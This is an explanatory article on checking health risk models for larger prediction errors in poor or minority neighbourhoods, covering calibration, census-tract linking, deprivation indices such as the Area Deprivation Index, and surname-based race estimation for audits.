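# Checking Health Risk Models for Unequal Error by Neighbourhood Income and Race, and Correcting It by Reweighting

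## What does it mean for a health risk model to work worse for some neighbourhoods?

A health risk model is a formula or trained program that uses what a hospital or insurer knows about a patient to predict the probability of a health event, such as a heart attack in the next ten years, or the cost of care. Most US hospitals now run such models inside their electronic records. The predictions can be wrong by more, or in a different direction, for people in some neighbourhoods than in others. The most concerning case is a model that is accurate on average but underestimates risk or cost for people in poor or mostly minority neighbourhoods, because a low prediction usually means less care.

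Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, point out that a person's risk can't be measured directly, as blood pressure can. A model estimates it from how often the event happened among other people with similar features, so the same person's estimated risk changes, sometimes greatly, with the choice of features. The estimate can be less accurate when those other people lived in different circumstances from the person being scored.

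### What the scores decide

Some health risk models predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Since 2012 the agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, has fined hospitals with excessive readmissions, so hospitals want to focus discharge planning and follow-up on the patients most likely to come back. Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, count more than 350 published models for this task. Health systems also rank patients to fill places in care-management programmes, where staff keep in touch with people who have complicated illnesses. One algorithm used for this purpose became notorious for using cost as a stand-in for need.

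Guidelines for preventive drugs set fixed thresholds for the risk score. The 2026 American guideline on cholesterol, as Khan and Eaton summarise it in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, recommends drug treatment for adults without known heart disease whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is 5% or more. It recommends a high-intensity statin at 10% or more. Between 3% and 5%, a statin is reasonable after a talk with the doctor. If a patient's true risk is 6% but the score is 4%, the guideline lists a statin only as reasonable, although the true risk is high enough for it to recommend treatment.

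A patient whose score is too low goes without care such as follow-up after discharge or a statin. Wang and colleagues treat this as the more worrying mistake in readmission planning, because the hospital misses a chance to intervene, whereas a score that is too high mostly wastes resources. With a drug, a score that is too high matters more, since it can mean years of unnecessary treatment. Paulus and Kent sort these cases by whether a patient would always prefer a high score or always prefer a low one. For a scarce place in a care programme, everyone wants a high score. For a statin, patient and doctor both want an accurate score. When the score informs a decision about involuntary commitment, people want a low score, so overprediction does the harm.

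### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a hospital scores 200 patients at discharge, 100 from a better-off neighbourhood and 100 from a poorer one. To keep the arithmetic small, let the model give only two scores, 10% and 30%, each to half of the patients in each place. The hospital phones everyone with a score of 20% or more. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Better-off neighbourhood | Poorer neighbourhood |
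|---|---|---|
| 50 patients with a score of 10% | 5 return | 10 return |
| 50 patients with a score of 30% | 15 return | 24 return |
| Returns the model expected | 20 | 20 |
| Returns that happened | 20 | 34 |
| Average prediction error | 0 | −14 percentage points |
| False negative rate | 25% | 29% |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Prevalence is the share of a group that has the event. Here it is 20% in the better-off neighbourhood and 34% in the poorer one.

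Prediction error is the predicted outcome minus the observed one. It is a crude measure for a single patient. Someone with a score of 30% who returns counts as an error of −70 points, because the observed outcome is 100%. The error becomes useful when averaged over a group. The model predicted that 20% of patients from the poorer neighbourhood would return, and 34% did, so the average error is −14 points. A negative average means that the model underpredicts for that group.

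Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. Of patients with a score of 10%, about one in ten should return. In the better-off neighbourhood, 5 of 50 did, as predicted. In the poorer one, 10 of 50 did, so a score of 10% there corresponds to a risk of 20%.

In this field, "discrimination" means how well a model ranks patients by risk and does not refer to prejudice. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who returned had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

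The false negative rate is the share of patients who had the event but whom the model did not flag. In the better-off neighbourhood, 5 of the 20 patients who came back had not received a phone call, or 25%. In the poorer one, it was 10 of 34, or 29%.

The last row of the table shows the same AUC in both neighbourhoods, although the model's predictions are accurate for one and far too low for the other. This can happen because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in a group keeps the order the same, so the AUC doesn't change. A developer who checked only the AUC would conclude that the model served both neighbourhoods equally well. But none of the 50 low-scoring patients in the poorer neighbourhood got a phone call, even though they came back at a rate of 20%, which is the hospital's threshold for calling.

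Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Maryland. They applied the Medicare agency's readmission formula, with its published coefficients, to patients from the poorest quarter of ZIP codes by median income and to everyone else. The formula ranked patients by risk about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.67 for the low-income group and 0.65 for the rest. Its average predictions were also nearly the same, at 10.7% and 10.4%. But the observed rate of unplanned readmission was 12.7% in the low-income group and 10.6% in the other. The comparison is rough because the predictions cover only medical patients and the observed rates cover all discharges. Still, almost all of the underprediction is in the low-income group.

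The level of a model's scores, as well as their order, affects how many people it selects for treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a test of two heart-risk models on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. But with a treatment threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other, which overestimated risk, would select 206. Even so, researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores for heart surgery, describes calibration as the measure that machine-learning studies most commonly omit.

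A miscalibrated model can also overpredict risk in some neighbourhoods and underpredict it in others. *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* reports that, among European American patients, a model for bowel cancer and its advanced precursors overpredicted risk for those in affluent neighbourhoods and underpredicted it for those in disadvantaged ones. These errors partly cancel in the average, so a model can look accurate overall and still be wrong in nearly every neighbourhood.

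### A sicker neighbourhood is not a model error

In the invented example, the poorer neighbourhood has more readmissions, but that alone doesn't mean the model is wrong. If the model had predicted 34 readmissions there and 34 patients had come back, the neighbourhood would be just as sick and the model would have been right about it. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, use "bias" for a difference between groups in a model's predictions, including how accurate those are, and "disparity" for a difference in health or quality of care that comes with disadvantage. Correcting a model does not directly reduce disparity, but a correct model can let a hospital send help where the sickness is.

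Differences in prevalence also make some error rates hard to interpret. Paulus and Kent give the example of a test that labels people high or low risk. In a group of 100 where 20 have the event, the test catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 16 of the other 80. Half of the people labelled high risk then have the event, as do about 6% of those labelled low risk. In a group where 30 in 100 have the event, the test has to flag more people to keep those two percentages the same. The share of people without the event who are wrongly flagged rises from 20% to about 39%, while the false negative rate, by the same arithmetic, falls from 20% to roughly 9%. The error rates differ even though each label means the same risk in both groups. Unless prediction is perfect, a model cannot have both equal calibration and equal error rates in groups whose prevalence differs.

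Wang and colleagues found an unexpected result when they tested LACE, a readmission score with four inputs, on patients in Maryland. Its false negative rate, the share of readmissions it missed, was 71% for higher-income patients and 65% for low-income patients. They suggest that higher-income patients use hospitals more readily, even when their risk was not high, while low-income patients put off care. That may be right, but the low-income group also had a higher readmission rate, which would tend to produce a gap in the same direction even if both groups used hospitals in the same way. A lower false negative rate in poor neighbourhoods is therefore weak evidence that a model serves them well, and auditors also need to check calibration.

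All of this assumes that the records show who needed care, which is less certain for patients who have trouble getting it.

### Why auditors turn to the census

To compare errors between rich and poor patients, an auditor has to know which patients are which, and medical records rarely include that information. Bhavsar, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Value of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status in Predicting Risk of Outcomes*, note that electronic health records do not reliably collect social and demographic information. The health plans in *The Patient Outcomes Research To Advance Learning (PORTAL) Network*, a research cohort of overweight adults, do not routinely ask members about education or income. Many clinical algorithms also ignore income, education and housing, according to *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*.

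Health records have a field for race, but it is often empty or wrong. In a national collection of COVID-19 records, *Issues With Variability in Electronic Health Record Data About Race and Ethnicity* found that 20.7% departed in some way from the standard categories, including 11.7% that lacked race or ethnicity. Wrong entries are harder to spot than missing ones. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison with patients' own reports, in which the records correctly identified 70.9% of the Black patients and 83.8% of the Hispanic patients. The records rarely labelled other patients as Black or Hispanic, so the typical error is to leave people out of the minority group, and an audit that relied on the field would miss many of the patients it was meant to study.

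Nearly every record does have an address. *Patient Portal Activation Disparities by Ward, Census Tract, and Zip Code* examined 72,417 neurology patients in and around Washington, DC, and left only 0.9% unmapped because their address was a post office box. For an older study of heart attacks in four US communities, *Neighborhood socioeconomic status, Medicaid coverage and medical management of myocardial infarction*, a commercial firm matched 93% of the addresses from medical records exactly and placed another 2% in the right small area.

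That small area is usually a census tract, a subdivision of a county that the US Census Bureau draws for presenting statistics and tries to keep stable over time. The Bureau's *Geographic Terms and Concepts* puts a tract's population at 1,200 to 8,000 people, with 4,000 as the ideal. The Bureau divides tracts into block groups of about 1,500 people. According to a guide from UCI Libraries, these are the smallest areas for which the Bureau publishes figures from its sample surveys.

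Most of the figures come from the American Community Survey, in which the Bureau asks a sample of households every year about topics such as income, schooling, work and housing. One year's sample includes few households in any one tract, so *Characterizing the neighborhood risk environment in multisite clinic-based cohort studies*, a protocol for clinics that want to make the link, recommends the more reliable estimates that pool five years of answers. The protocol uses three of the more than 20,000 available variables: unemployment, high school education and poverty.

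A census figure used in this way is an area measure. It describes the neighbourhood and stands in for missing data about the person, so a surgeon and a cleaner on the same street are assigned the same income. This loses real detail about individuals, but an area measure is enough to check whether a model errs more in poor tracts than in rich ones.

### The order of an audit

Such checks are newer than the models. Wang and colleagues developed a checklist in 2022, applied it to four widely used readmission models, and found no validation study that had compared performance between racial or economic groups. Runquist (2026) argues in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that health systems are still adopting AI faster than they build the governance needed to detect inequity.

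To audit a model, the auditor first matches each patient's address to a tract and groups the tracts, for example by median income. The auditor then compares predicted with observed outcomes in each group, much as in the table above. If there is a gap, the auditor looks for its cause before changing the model, because a model trained on too few patients from poor tracts needs a different fix from one trained on an outcome that is poorly recorded.

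It makes sense to choose a remedy only after that. Reweighting gives some training records more influence than others when the developer fits the model, so that a mistake on a patient from a poor tract, for example, counts for more. Another option is to add a measure of neighbourhood deprivation to the inputs, which was enough for European American patients in the bowel cancer model.

After the remedy, the auditor checks the model again on patients not used in training. This check covers every group, because a change that improves predictions for one neighbourhood can worsen them for another. It also needs repeating later because referral patterns and treatments change, and Van Calster and colleagues count such changes among the reasons a well-calibrated model loses its calibration.

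## How are patients linked to census data, and what does the link measure?

Software turns the address in a patient's record into a point on a map and finds the census tract that contains it. The auditor then attaches survey figures for the tract and sorts patients into groups, usually fifths, from the least to the most deprived. Most of this runs automatically, but errors can enter at every step, and several of them affect poor patients more than others.

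### From an address to a tract

Clerks type addresses in different ways, so a program first corrects the spelling, expands abbreviations and moves apartment numbers to the right field. This can't fix a post office box address, which doesn't show where the patient lives, so auditors usually leave those records out. The Washington neurology study lost few patients this way, but the loss is probably larger in rural areas, where some people don't get mail delivered at home.

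Homeless patients are harder to link correctly because they may give the address of a shelter, a relative or the hospital itself, and the software assigns them the tract of that building. Dropping these records removes some of the poorest patients from the audit, but keeping them adds neighbourhood figures that are poor measures of these patients' circumstances. The auditor can at least count the records and check whether excluding them changes the result.

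Geocoding software then converts the address to a latitude and longitude. It looks up the street in a reference file that lists the range of house numbers on each stretch of road, and estimates where along that stretch the house stands. When it can match only the street or the ZIP code, it may return the midpoint of that street or ZIP code area, which can be in the wrong tract.

*Area Deprivation and Social Vulnerability Are Associated with Pediatric Vision Screening Outcomes* describes a typical way to link patients to census data, in a programme that tests children's eyesight in Orange County, California. The researchers sent the addresses of the children's schools in batches to Google's geocoding service, then used the Census Bureau's 2022 boundary files to find the tract and block group for each location. The census figures therefore describe the area around the school, which may not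 be where the child lives.

An auditor who uses today's address for a hospital stay five years ago will also put some patients in the wrong neighbourhood because they have moved since, especially renters, who move more often than owners. Using the address from the day the model made its prediction avoids this error, but only if someone kept that address. The archive behind *Rural–urban health disparities for mood disorders and obesity in a midwestern community* holds every address that residents have had in its three counties, but most hospitals have no such record.

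Many datasets contain a ZIP code but no street address. The Postal Service draws ZIP codes for delivering mail, and they do not follow tract lines. The Census Bureau therefore publishes figures for approximate equivalents, ZIP Code Tabulation Areas. *Factors Associated With Disparities in Hospital Readmission Rates Among US Adults* linked Medicare patients to these areas, sorted the areas into fifths, and compared the highest-risk fifth with the rest. The link failed for fewer than 1% of patients, but a ZIP code often covers several tracts and can mix rich streets with poor ones. A nine-digit ZIP code covers a much smaller area. *Association of Hospital Quality and Neighborhood Deprivation With Mortality After Inpatient Surgery* used nine-digit codes to assign each patient a deprivation score.

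### Joining the right figures

Every tract has an 11-digit code for the state, county and tract, and a twelfth digit marks the block group. An auditor joins the survey figures by matching these codes. Both datasets must use the same boundaries, which the Bureau revises for the census every ten years, splitting tracts that have grown and merging some that have shrunk. For this reason, the National Neighborhood Data Archive's *Understanding Geographies in NaNDA* (2025) distinguishes 2010 and 2020 versions of both tracts and ZIP areas. If an auditor joins 2010 figures to 2020 tracts, some codes will have no match, which is easy to notice, but others will match an area whose boundaries have changed, an error that is hard to notice.

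The survey years should also match the years of the patient data. The surgery study used the 2018 version of its index for this reason, and the vision study used estimates for 2018 to 2022.

Even the right figures can be noisy, especially for block groups. *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index* (Petterson, 2023) examined the tenth of block groups with the lowest home ownership. The survey's estimates of median home value there averaged about $350,000, with an average margin of error of $105,418. The survey takes home values only from owners, who are few in these block groups. Such noise puts some areas in the wrong fifth, which tends to make a real gap between fifths look smaller. Tract figures are steadier because they draw on more households, but a tract also mixes more kinds of people.

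The last step is to sort patients into groups by neighbourhood deprivation, and the main choice is between national and local cut points. A hospital in a poor county may have almost no patients in the least deprived fifth of the nation, which leaves too few to compare with its other patients. Local fifths avoid this problem, but "most deprived" then refers to a different level of deprivation at each hospital.

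### How a deprivation index is built

An auditor can sort census tracts by a single measure, such as the poverty rate, but many prefer a deprivation index, which combines several measures. The best known in the US is the Area Deprivation Index, which Gopal Singh published in 2003. Stanford's *Reproducible Area Deprivation Index (ReADI)* describes the method.

Singh started with 21 indicators from the 1990 census. He ran a factor analysis, a technique that looks for one underlying quantity to explain why a set of measures rise and fall together. He kept the 17 indicators with the strongest ties to that quantity, and the analysis produced a weight for each. To score a tract, one first standardises each indicator:

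standardised value = (tract's value − average of all tracts) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely tracts differ, so a standardised value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average, whether the indicator is in dollars or per cent. The total for each tract is the sum of its 17 standardised values, each multiplied by its weight. Singh rescaled the totals to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, with higher scores for more deprived places.

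Other indices differ in their ingredients and their purpose.

| Index | What goes into it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Area Deprivation Index | 17 measures of income, education, employment and housing | Tracking inequality in death rates |
| Social Deprivation Index | 7 measures: poverty, schooling, single parents, renting, crowding, lack of a car, lack of work | Directing primary care and adjusting payments |
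| Social Vulnerability Index | 16 measures in four themes, one of which is racial and ethnic minority status | Planning for disasters |
| Neighborhood Stress Score | 7 measures of economic stress, such as poverty and unemployment | Adjusting Medicaid payments in Massachusetts |
| Index of Concentration at the Extremes | Counts of households at the top and bottom of the scale | Measuring segregation |

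The Index of Concentration at the Extremes has the simplest formula. In one version, it is the number of high-income White households minus the number of low-income Black households, divided by all households. A tract of 1,000 households, with 200 high-income White households and 350 low-income Black households, scores (200 − 350) ÷ 1,000, or −0.15. The scale runs from −1 to 1. A score near zero is ambiguous because the tract can have similar numbers of both groups or few households from either.

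The main question for an auditor choosing a neighbourhood index is whether it includes race. The Social Vulnerability Index includes both race and poverty, so if a model underpredicts in places with high scores, the auditor can't tell which of the two the error is associated with. The Area Deprivation Index and the Social Deprivation Index leave race out, so an auditor can examine race separately.

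### The dispute over home values

Most researchers download the Area Deprivation Index from the Neighborhood Atlas, a University of Wisconsin website that ranks block groups from least to most deprived. A 2023 study of New York State found that these rankings followed home values almost exactly (announced in UAlbany's *Study Suggests Common Tool for Measuring Socioeconomic Disparities May be Flawed*, 2023).

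The New York researchers checked with the Neighborhood Atlas team and concluded that the Atlas had not standardised its inputs, which gave extra weight to measures in dollars, above all home values. Petterson then reproduced the effect and measured its size. He downloaded the 17 census measures, applied Singh's weights without standardising the values first, and obtained rankings that correlated with the published ones at more than 0.9999. When he standardised the values, the correlation fell to 0.72. His worked example takes the value at the 85th percentile of deprivation for each measure, and three of the 17 are enough to show the problem:

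| Measure and value | Weight | Contribution, not standardised | Contribution, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| People below the poverty line: 21% | 0.0977 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Median income: $36,854 | −0.0977 | −3,600.64 | 0.09 |
| Median home value: $96,800 | −0.0688 | −6,659.84 | 0.05 |
| Total for all 17 measures | | −10,390.01 | 1.10 |

Without standardisation, home value and income make up 98.8% of the score because dollar amounts are larger numbers than percentages. Petterson could reproduce every block group's published rank to within two percentile points using only those two figures.

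The effect is large in cities with expensive housing. Medicare gives some groups of providers extra payments for patients in areas at or above the 85th percentile. None of the 532 block groups in Washington, DC, reaches that level on the published index, but 85 do after standardising. In Kansas, where homes are cheap, 30% of block groups reach it on the published index, compared with 13% on the standardised index. Respiratory Therapy (2025), a trade magazine, reported a similar case from San Francisco, where the index classified a struggling neighbourhood as highly advantaged. An auditor comparing the most and least deprived fifths there would have counted some poor patients among the well-off.

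The index's makers answered in July 2023 with an article, which the Center for Health Disparities Research introduced in *The Area Deprivation Index Is The Most Scientifically Validated Social Exposome Tool*. Petterson quotes them as arguing that opinion pieces "do not outweigh nearly 1000 peer reviewed scientific articles" linking the index to health. This doesn't answer the criticism, because income and home values also predict health, so an index made of little else would be linked to health too. The makers also released a new version of the index that month, which reduces the noise in small areas but, according to Petterson, does not address the standardisation problem.

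Petterson has a stake in this because he worked at the centre that produces the Social Deprivation Index, but others have since reached the same conclusion. Chen and Hammill (2026), in *Revisiting the Area Deprivation Index*, re-estimated the weights from recent data and found substantial changes in many places with high home values but low employment and education.

*Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices* (Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf, 2026) compared the published index with the paper's own corrected version, ReADI. The two differed by at least 20 percentile points in 26% of block groups. Not all of the difference comes from standardising, because ReADI also has new weights and updated definitions. For example, it counts people without a high school diploma, while Singh counted those with less than nine years of school.

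Gladish and colleagues then checked which index tracked life expectancy better. They found no significant difference where the two indexes disagreed by less than 20 points. Where they disagreed by 40 points or more, in tracts that together have about 13 million residents, ReADI explained 6.6 percentage points more of the variation in life expectancy. So an older audit that used the published index may be sound in places with ordinary house prices. There is little reason to use that index in a new audit, because ReADI is free and Rollings, Melendez and colleagues (2024) offer another standardised version in *Standardized Area Deprivation Index (ADI) by Census Block Group*.

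The Center for Health Disparities Research's *About the Neighborhood Atlas® and Area Deprivation Index (ADI)* advises using the index only for block groups and calls linking it to tracts or ZIP codes "not a validated approach". However, Singh derived the index's weights from tracts. ReADI avoids this mismatch by estimating separate weights for block groups, tracts and counties.

### Measuring a single home

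The HOUSES index uses the same address to describe a single home instead of a neighbourhood. *A Novel Socioeconomic Measure Using Individual Housing Data in Cardiovascular Outcome Research* describes how its developers built it in two counties, one in Minnesota and one in Missouri. They geocoded each address, matched the point to a land parcel, and used the parcel's number to find the county assessor's record of the property.

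The index combines the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, the floor area and the estimated value of the building from that record. Its developers standardise each item within the county, add them up, and usually divide the homes into quarters by their totals. According to *Socioeconomic Inequities in Preemptive Kidney Transplantation and Graft Survival*, 41 publications have linked the index to 62 outcomes in about 1.5 million patients.

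HOUSES can distinguish a surgeon from a cleaner on the same street if their homes differ, which no tract figure can do, but it measures housing rather than income. A large house shared by three poor families gets a high score, as does a valuable home owned by a retired couple with a small pension. Because its makers standardise scores within each county, a home in the bottom quarter of a rich county may be better than one in the middle of a poor county. The index also needs assessors' data, and an audit of dementia models that used both HOUSES and the Area Deprivation Index had HOUSES for only one of its two groups of patients. An asthma audit also relied on HOUSES.

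### How well does an area stand in for a person?

Answering this requires both area figures and facts about each person, and health systems rarely have the second. Limburg, Rehkopf and colleagues had both for *Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality* (2025) because two of them work at the Census Bureau. They used anonymous personal codes to link the health records of 2.8 million patients, from 947 primary care practices in all 50 states, to the patients' own answers to the American Community Survey and to dates of death.

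The study covered the five indices in the table above (with both versions of the Area Deprivation Index) and two other measures. The researchers calculated most of them for tracts and block groups, and added each person's education, household poverty and occupation. They then tested how strongly each measure was associated with high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and death.

The most important result for an audit is that correlations between the area measures and the individual ones ranged from 0.11 to 0.33. At 0.33, the area measure accounts for about 11% of the variation between people, and at 0.11, about 1%. Someone's tract is therefore a weak predictor of their own schooling or income.

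The area measures did much better at predicting illness. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Linking Health Records to Census Bureau Data* (2026) reports that people in the most deprived areas were in some cases more than twice as likely as people in the least deprived areas to have one of the three diseases. The area measures were generally stronger predictors of these diseases than the patient's own education or poverty, but weaker predictors of death.

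The area measure predicts diabetes better than personal poverty does, even though it is a poor stand-in for personal poverty. One possible explanation is that the neighbourhood itself affects health. Trinidad and Brokamp (2022) give this as a reason for using area measures, separate from their use as a substitute for missing personal data. Another is that the personal data were out of date. The survey answers came from 2005 to 2022 and the diagnoses from 2019 to 2021, so some patients' recorded income may have been more than a decade old. That would also make the correlations look weaker than they are.

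Singh's version of the Area Deprivation Index, with standardised inputs, gave the most consistent results across racial groups and across urban and rural areas. Both area and individual measures predicted less well in small towns and rural areas, where the Neighborhood Atlas version failed to predict high blood pressure at all. Using census tracts or block groups made little difference. The practices were not a random sample. The study may also understate illness among people with poor access to care, because a diagnosis appears in the records only if the patient saw a doctor.

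Some health systems would like to ask only patients from poor areas about problems such as hunger or unstable housing, so that other patients can skip the questionnaire. *Performance of 2-Stage Health-Related Social Needs Screening Using Area-Level Measures* (2025) found this approach suboptimal.

### How averaging shrinks a gap

When an area is a weak stand-in for a person, a comparison between areas understates the gap between people. Suppose 30% of residents in poor tracts are poor, and 8% elsewhere. Suppose also that a model underpredicts risk by 5 percentage points for poor people and is right on average for everyone else. Then the average underprediction is:

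- in poor tracts, 30% of 5 points, or 1.5 points
- elsewhere, 8% of 5 points, or 0.4 points

The gap between tracts is 1.1 points, although the gap between poor people and others is 5. The gap between areas equals the gap between people multiplied by the difference in the areas' shares of poor residents, here 0.22. A 1-point gap between tracts therefore doesn't mean that the problem is small. The smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance, and detecting it takes about 20 times as many patients, other things being equal. The same arithmetic applies to race, which is one reason BISG, a method for estimating race, uses surnames as well as addresses.

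Dividing the 1.1-point gap between tracts by 0.22 recovers the 5-point underprediction for poor people only if the neighbourhood itself has no effect on the error, so that a poor person gets the same underprediction in any tract and a better-off person gets none. If the model also underpredicts by 1 point for the better-off residents of poor tracts, perhaps because the nearest clinic is far away, the gap becomes 1.8 points. Dividing that by 0.22 gives 8.2 points for poor people, although the true figure is still 5.

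The tract figures can't reveal which of these situations holds. Drawing conclusions about individuals from averages over groups is known as the ecological fallacy. Three very different models would produce the same 1.1 points:

| Who gets the underprediction | Poor tracts | Elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor people everywhere, 5 points | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Everyone in poor tracts, 1.1 points | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
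| Only better-off people in poor tracts, about 1.6 points | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

In the last row, the model underpredicts for people who live in poor tracts, but it is accurate for every poor person. An auditor who reported that it "underpredicts for the poor" would be wrong, and a correction aimed at poor patients would make their predictions worse. The comparison supports a statement about places, which is enough for some purposes, such as deciding where to send extra nurses.

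The measured gap also depends on where tract boundaries are drawn, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. For example, an area might have four blocks of equal size, two where half the residents are poor and two where a tenth are. If one tract contains both poorer blocks and another contains both better-off ones, the same 5-point error produces a 2-point gap between the tracts. If each tract contains one block of each kind, both are 30% poor and the gap is zero, even though the patients and the model are the same.

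Larger areas usually mix people more, so they tend to hide more of the difference in error between groups. If poor ZIP codes are 22% poor and the others 12%, the 5-point error for poor people appears as only a half-point gap between the two sets of ZIP codes. The Maryland comparison of readmission predictions grouped patients by ZIP code, so the underprediction found for low-income areas may well be larger for low-income people. If street addresses are available, an auditor can repeat the comparison with block groups, tracts and ZIP codes to see how much the gap changes.

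## How can racial gaps be estimated when race is not recorded?

An auditor can sort patients by the racial make-up of their census tract, or estimate each patient's probable race from surname and address. Sorting by tract shows whether a model errs more in mostly Black neighbourhoods, including among their White residents. This is useful to a health system deciding where to open a clinic, but it is less informative about Black patients as a group, because many live elsewhere. Averaging over tracts also makes the measured gap between races smaller, as it does for the gap between rich and poor.

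Researchers can estimate each person's race to try to measure the gap between Black patients and others directly. These estimates are for checking a model, and whether race should be one of its inputs is a separate question.

### From a surname and an address to a probability

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which came out of health research and later spread to checks on lenders. It gives each person a probability for each of six groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial. The formula is:

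P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

P(race | surname) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, from a Census Bureau list of common surnames. P(place | race) is the share of the group's national population that lives in the tract. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each group's product by the sum of the products for all groups gives probabilities that add up to 100%.

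Take a surname whose holders are half Black and half White, and a tract that holds ten times as large a share of the nation's Black residents as of its White residents. With only these two groups:

- Black: 0.5 × 10 = 5
- White: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- probability of being Black: 5 ÷ 5.5, or about 91%

For a neighbour whose surname is only 10% Black, the products are 1 and 0.9, and the probability falls to 53%. If the country has five White people for every Black person, the tract in this example has two Black residents for each White one, not ten. The formula uses the share of each group that lives in the tract, rather than the tract's racial make-up, because the surname figure already reflects each group's size and the make-up would count that size twice.

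BISG assumes that surname and place are independent among people of the same race, so that once you know someone's race, knowing their surname doesn't help predict where they live. This isn't strictly true. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, give the example of Asian Americans named Kim, who are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in Koreatown in Los Angeles. Relatives who share a surname also tend to live near each other.

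The method is still good at telling the larger groups apart. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, cite AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest groups, where AUC measures how well the probabilities rank a group's members above everyone else. For American Indians and Alaska Natives the AUC is 0.61, not much better than guessing. An extension called BIFSG adds the first name, which raised the correlation with reported race for Black mortgage applicants from 0.71 to 0.75, according to Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025), in *STRATA*.

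### Assigning a race or weighting the errors

The simplest way to use the probabilities is to assign each patient the most likely race and compare the groups as if race were known. Some auditors also set a threshold, such as 80%, and leave out patients whose highest probability is below it.

The alternative is to let every patient count in every group, in proportion to the probabilities:

average error for a group = sum of (probability × error) ÷ sum of probabilities

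A patient with a 91% probability of being Black and a 9% probability of being White counts as 0.91 of a person in the Black average and 0.09 in the White average. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members had reported their race when the company chose this approach to check its algorithms. It did so partly because Badrinarayanan and colleagues objected on principle to the company assigning a race to anyone.

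The two methods can give very different gaps from the same data. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an invented example of 200 loan applicants. A rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The auditor knows only where each applicant lives. The table gives the gap in approval rates, in percentage points, under two policies from the paper and a third that reverses the advantage within each neighbourhood. The weighted figures are calculated from the same counts.

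| Lending policy | True gap | Likeliest race | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Approve the disadvantaged group 10 points more often than its neighbours | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Approve the disadvantaged group 10 points less often than its neighbours | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

Assigning each person their most likely race puts everyone in the rich neighbourhood into the advantaged group. The auditor therefore measures the gap between neighbourhoods, which in all three cases is larger than the gap between the groups.

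Weighting gives the right answer only when neighbours get the same treatment whatever their race. In the last row, 20 points of the true gap come from where people live and 10 from unequal treatment of neighbours. The weighted estimate captures all of the 20 but only 1.6 of the 10, because nothing in the data distinguishes one neighbour from another. Surnames would help, though less for telling Black and White people apart, because they share many surnames. Missing this part of the gap is a problem for health models, because a racial audit should detect when a model underpredicts for Black patients compared with their White neighbours.

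Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million real mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which included the applicants' reported race. They had no surnames, so they used each tract's racial make-up as the probability. Assigning a race overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Most people lived in tracts where lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, as in the last row of the table. Raising the threshold for assigning a race from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and raised the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%.

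Assigning a race doesn't always exaggerate gaps, however. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, matched about 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who report their race when they register, to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. By reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters. The researchers first replaced each premium with the average for the voter's reported race, so that only mislabelling could change the gap. Assigning races by BIFSG then shrank it to $1.71, because each group now included people of other races. With the original premiums, the same labels gave a gap of $3.42, because the mislabelled voters were not typical of their race, which more than cancelled the shrinkage. For Hispanic and Asian voters, the gaps using BIFSG and the original premiums were slightly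 too small.

So an auditor can't assume that the true gap lies between the two estimates. Xin and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that auditors generally can't determine the exact gap from this kind of data, only a range of possible values.

### How wrong could a weighted error rate be?

Wastvedt and colleagues worked out such a range for the measures that auditors of health models use, including the false negative rate. Their method starts from the weighted rate and calculates how far errors in the probabilities could have moved it.

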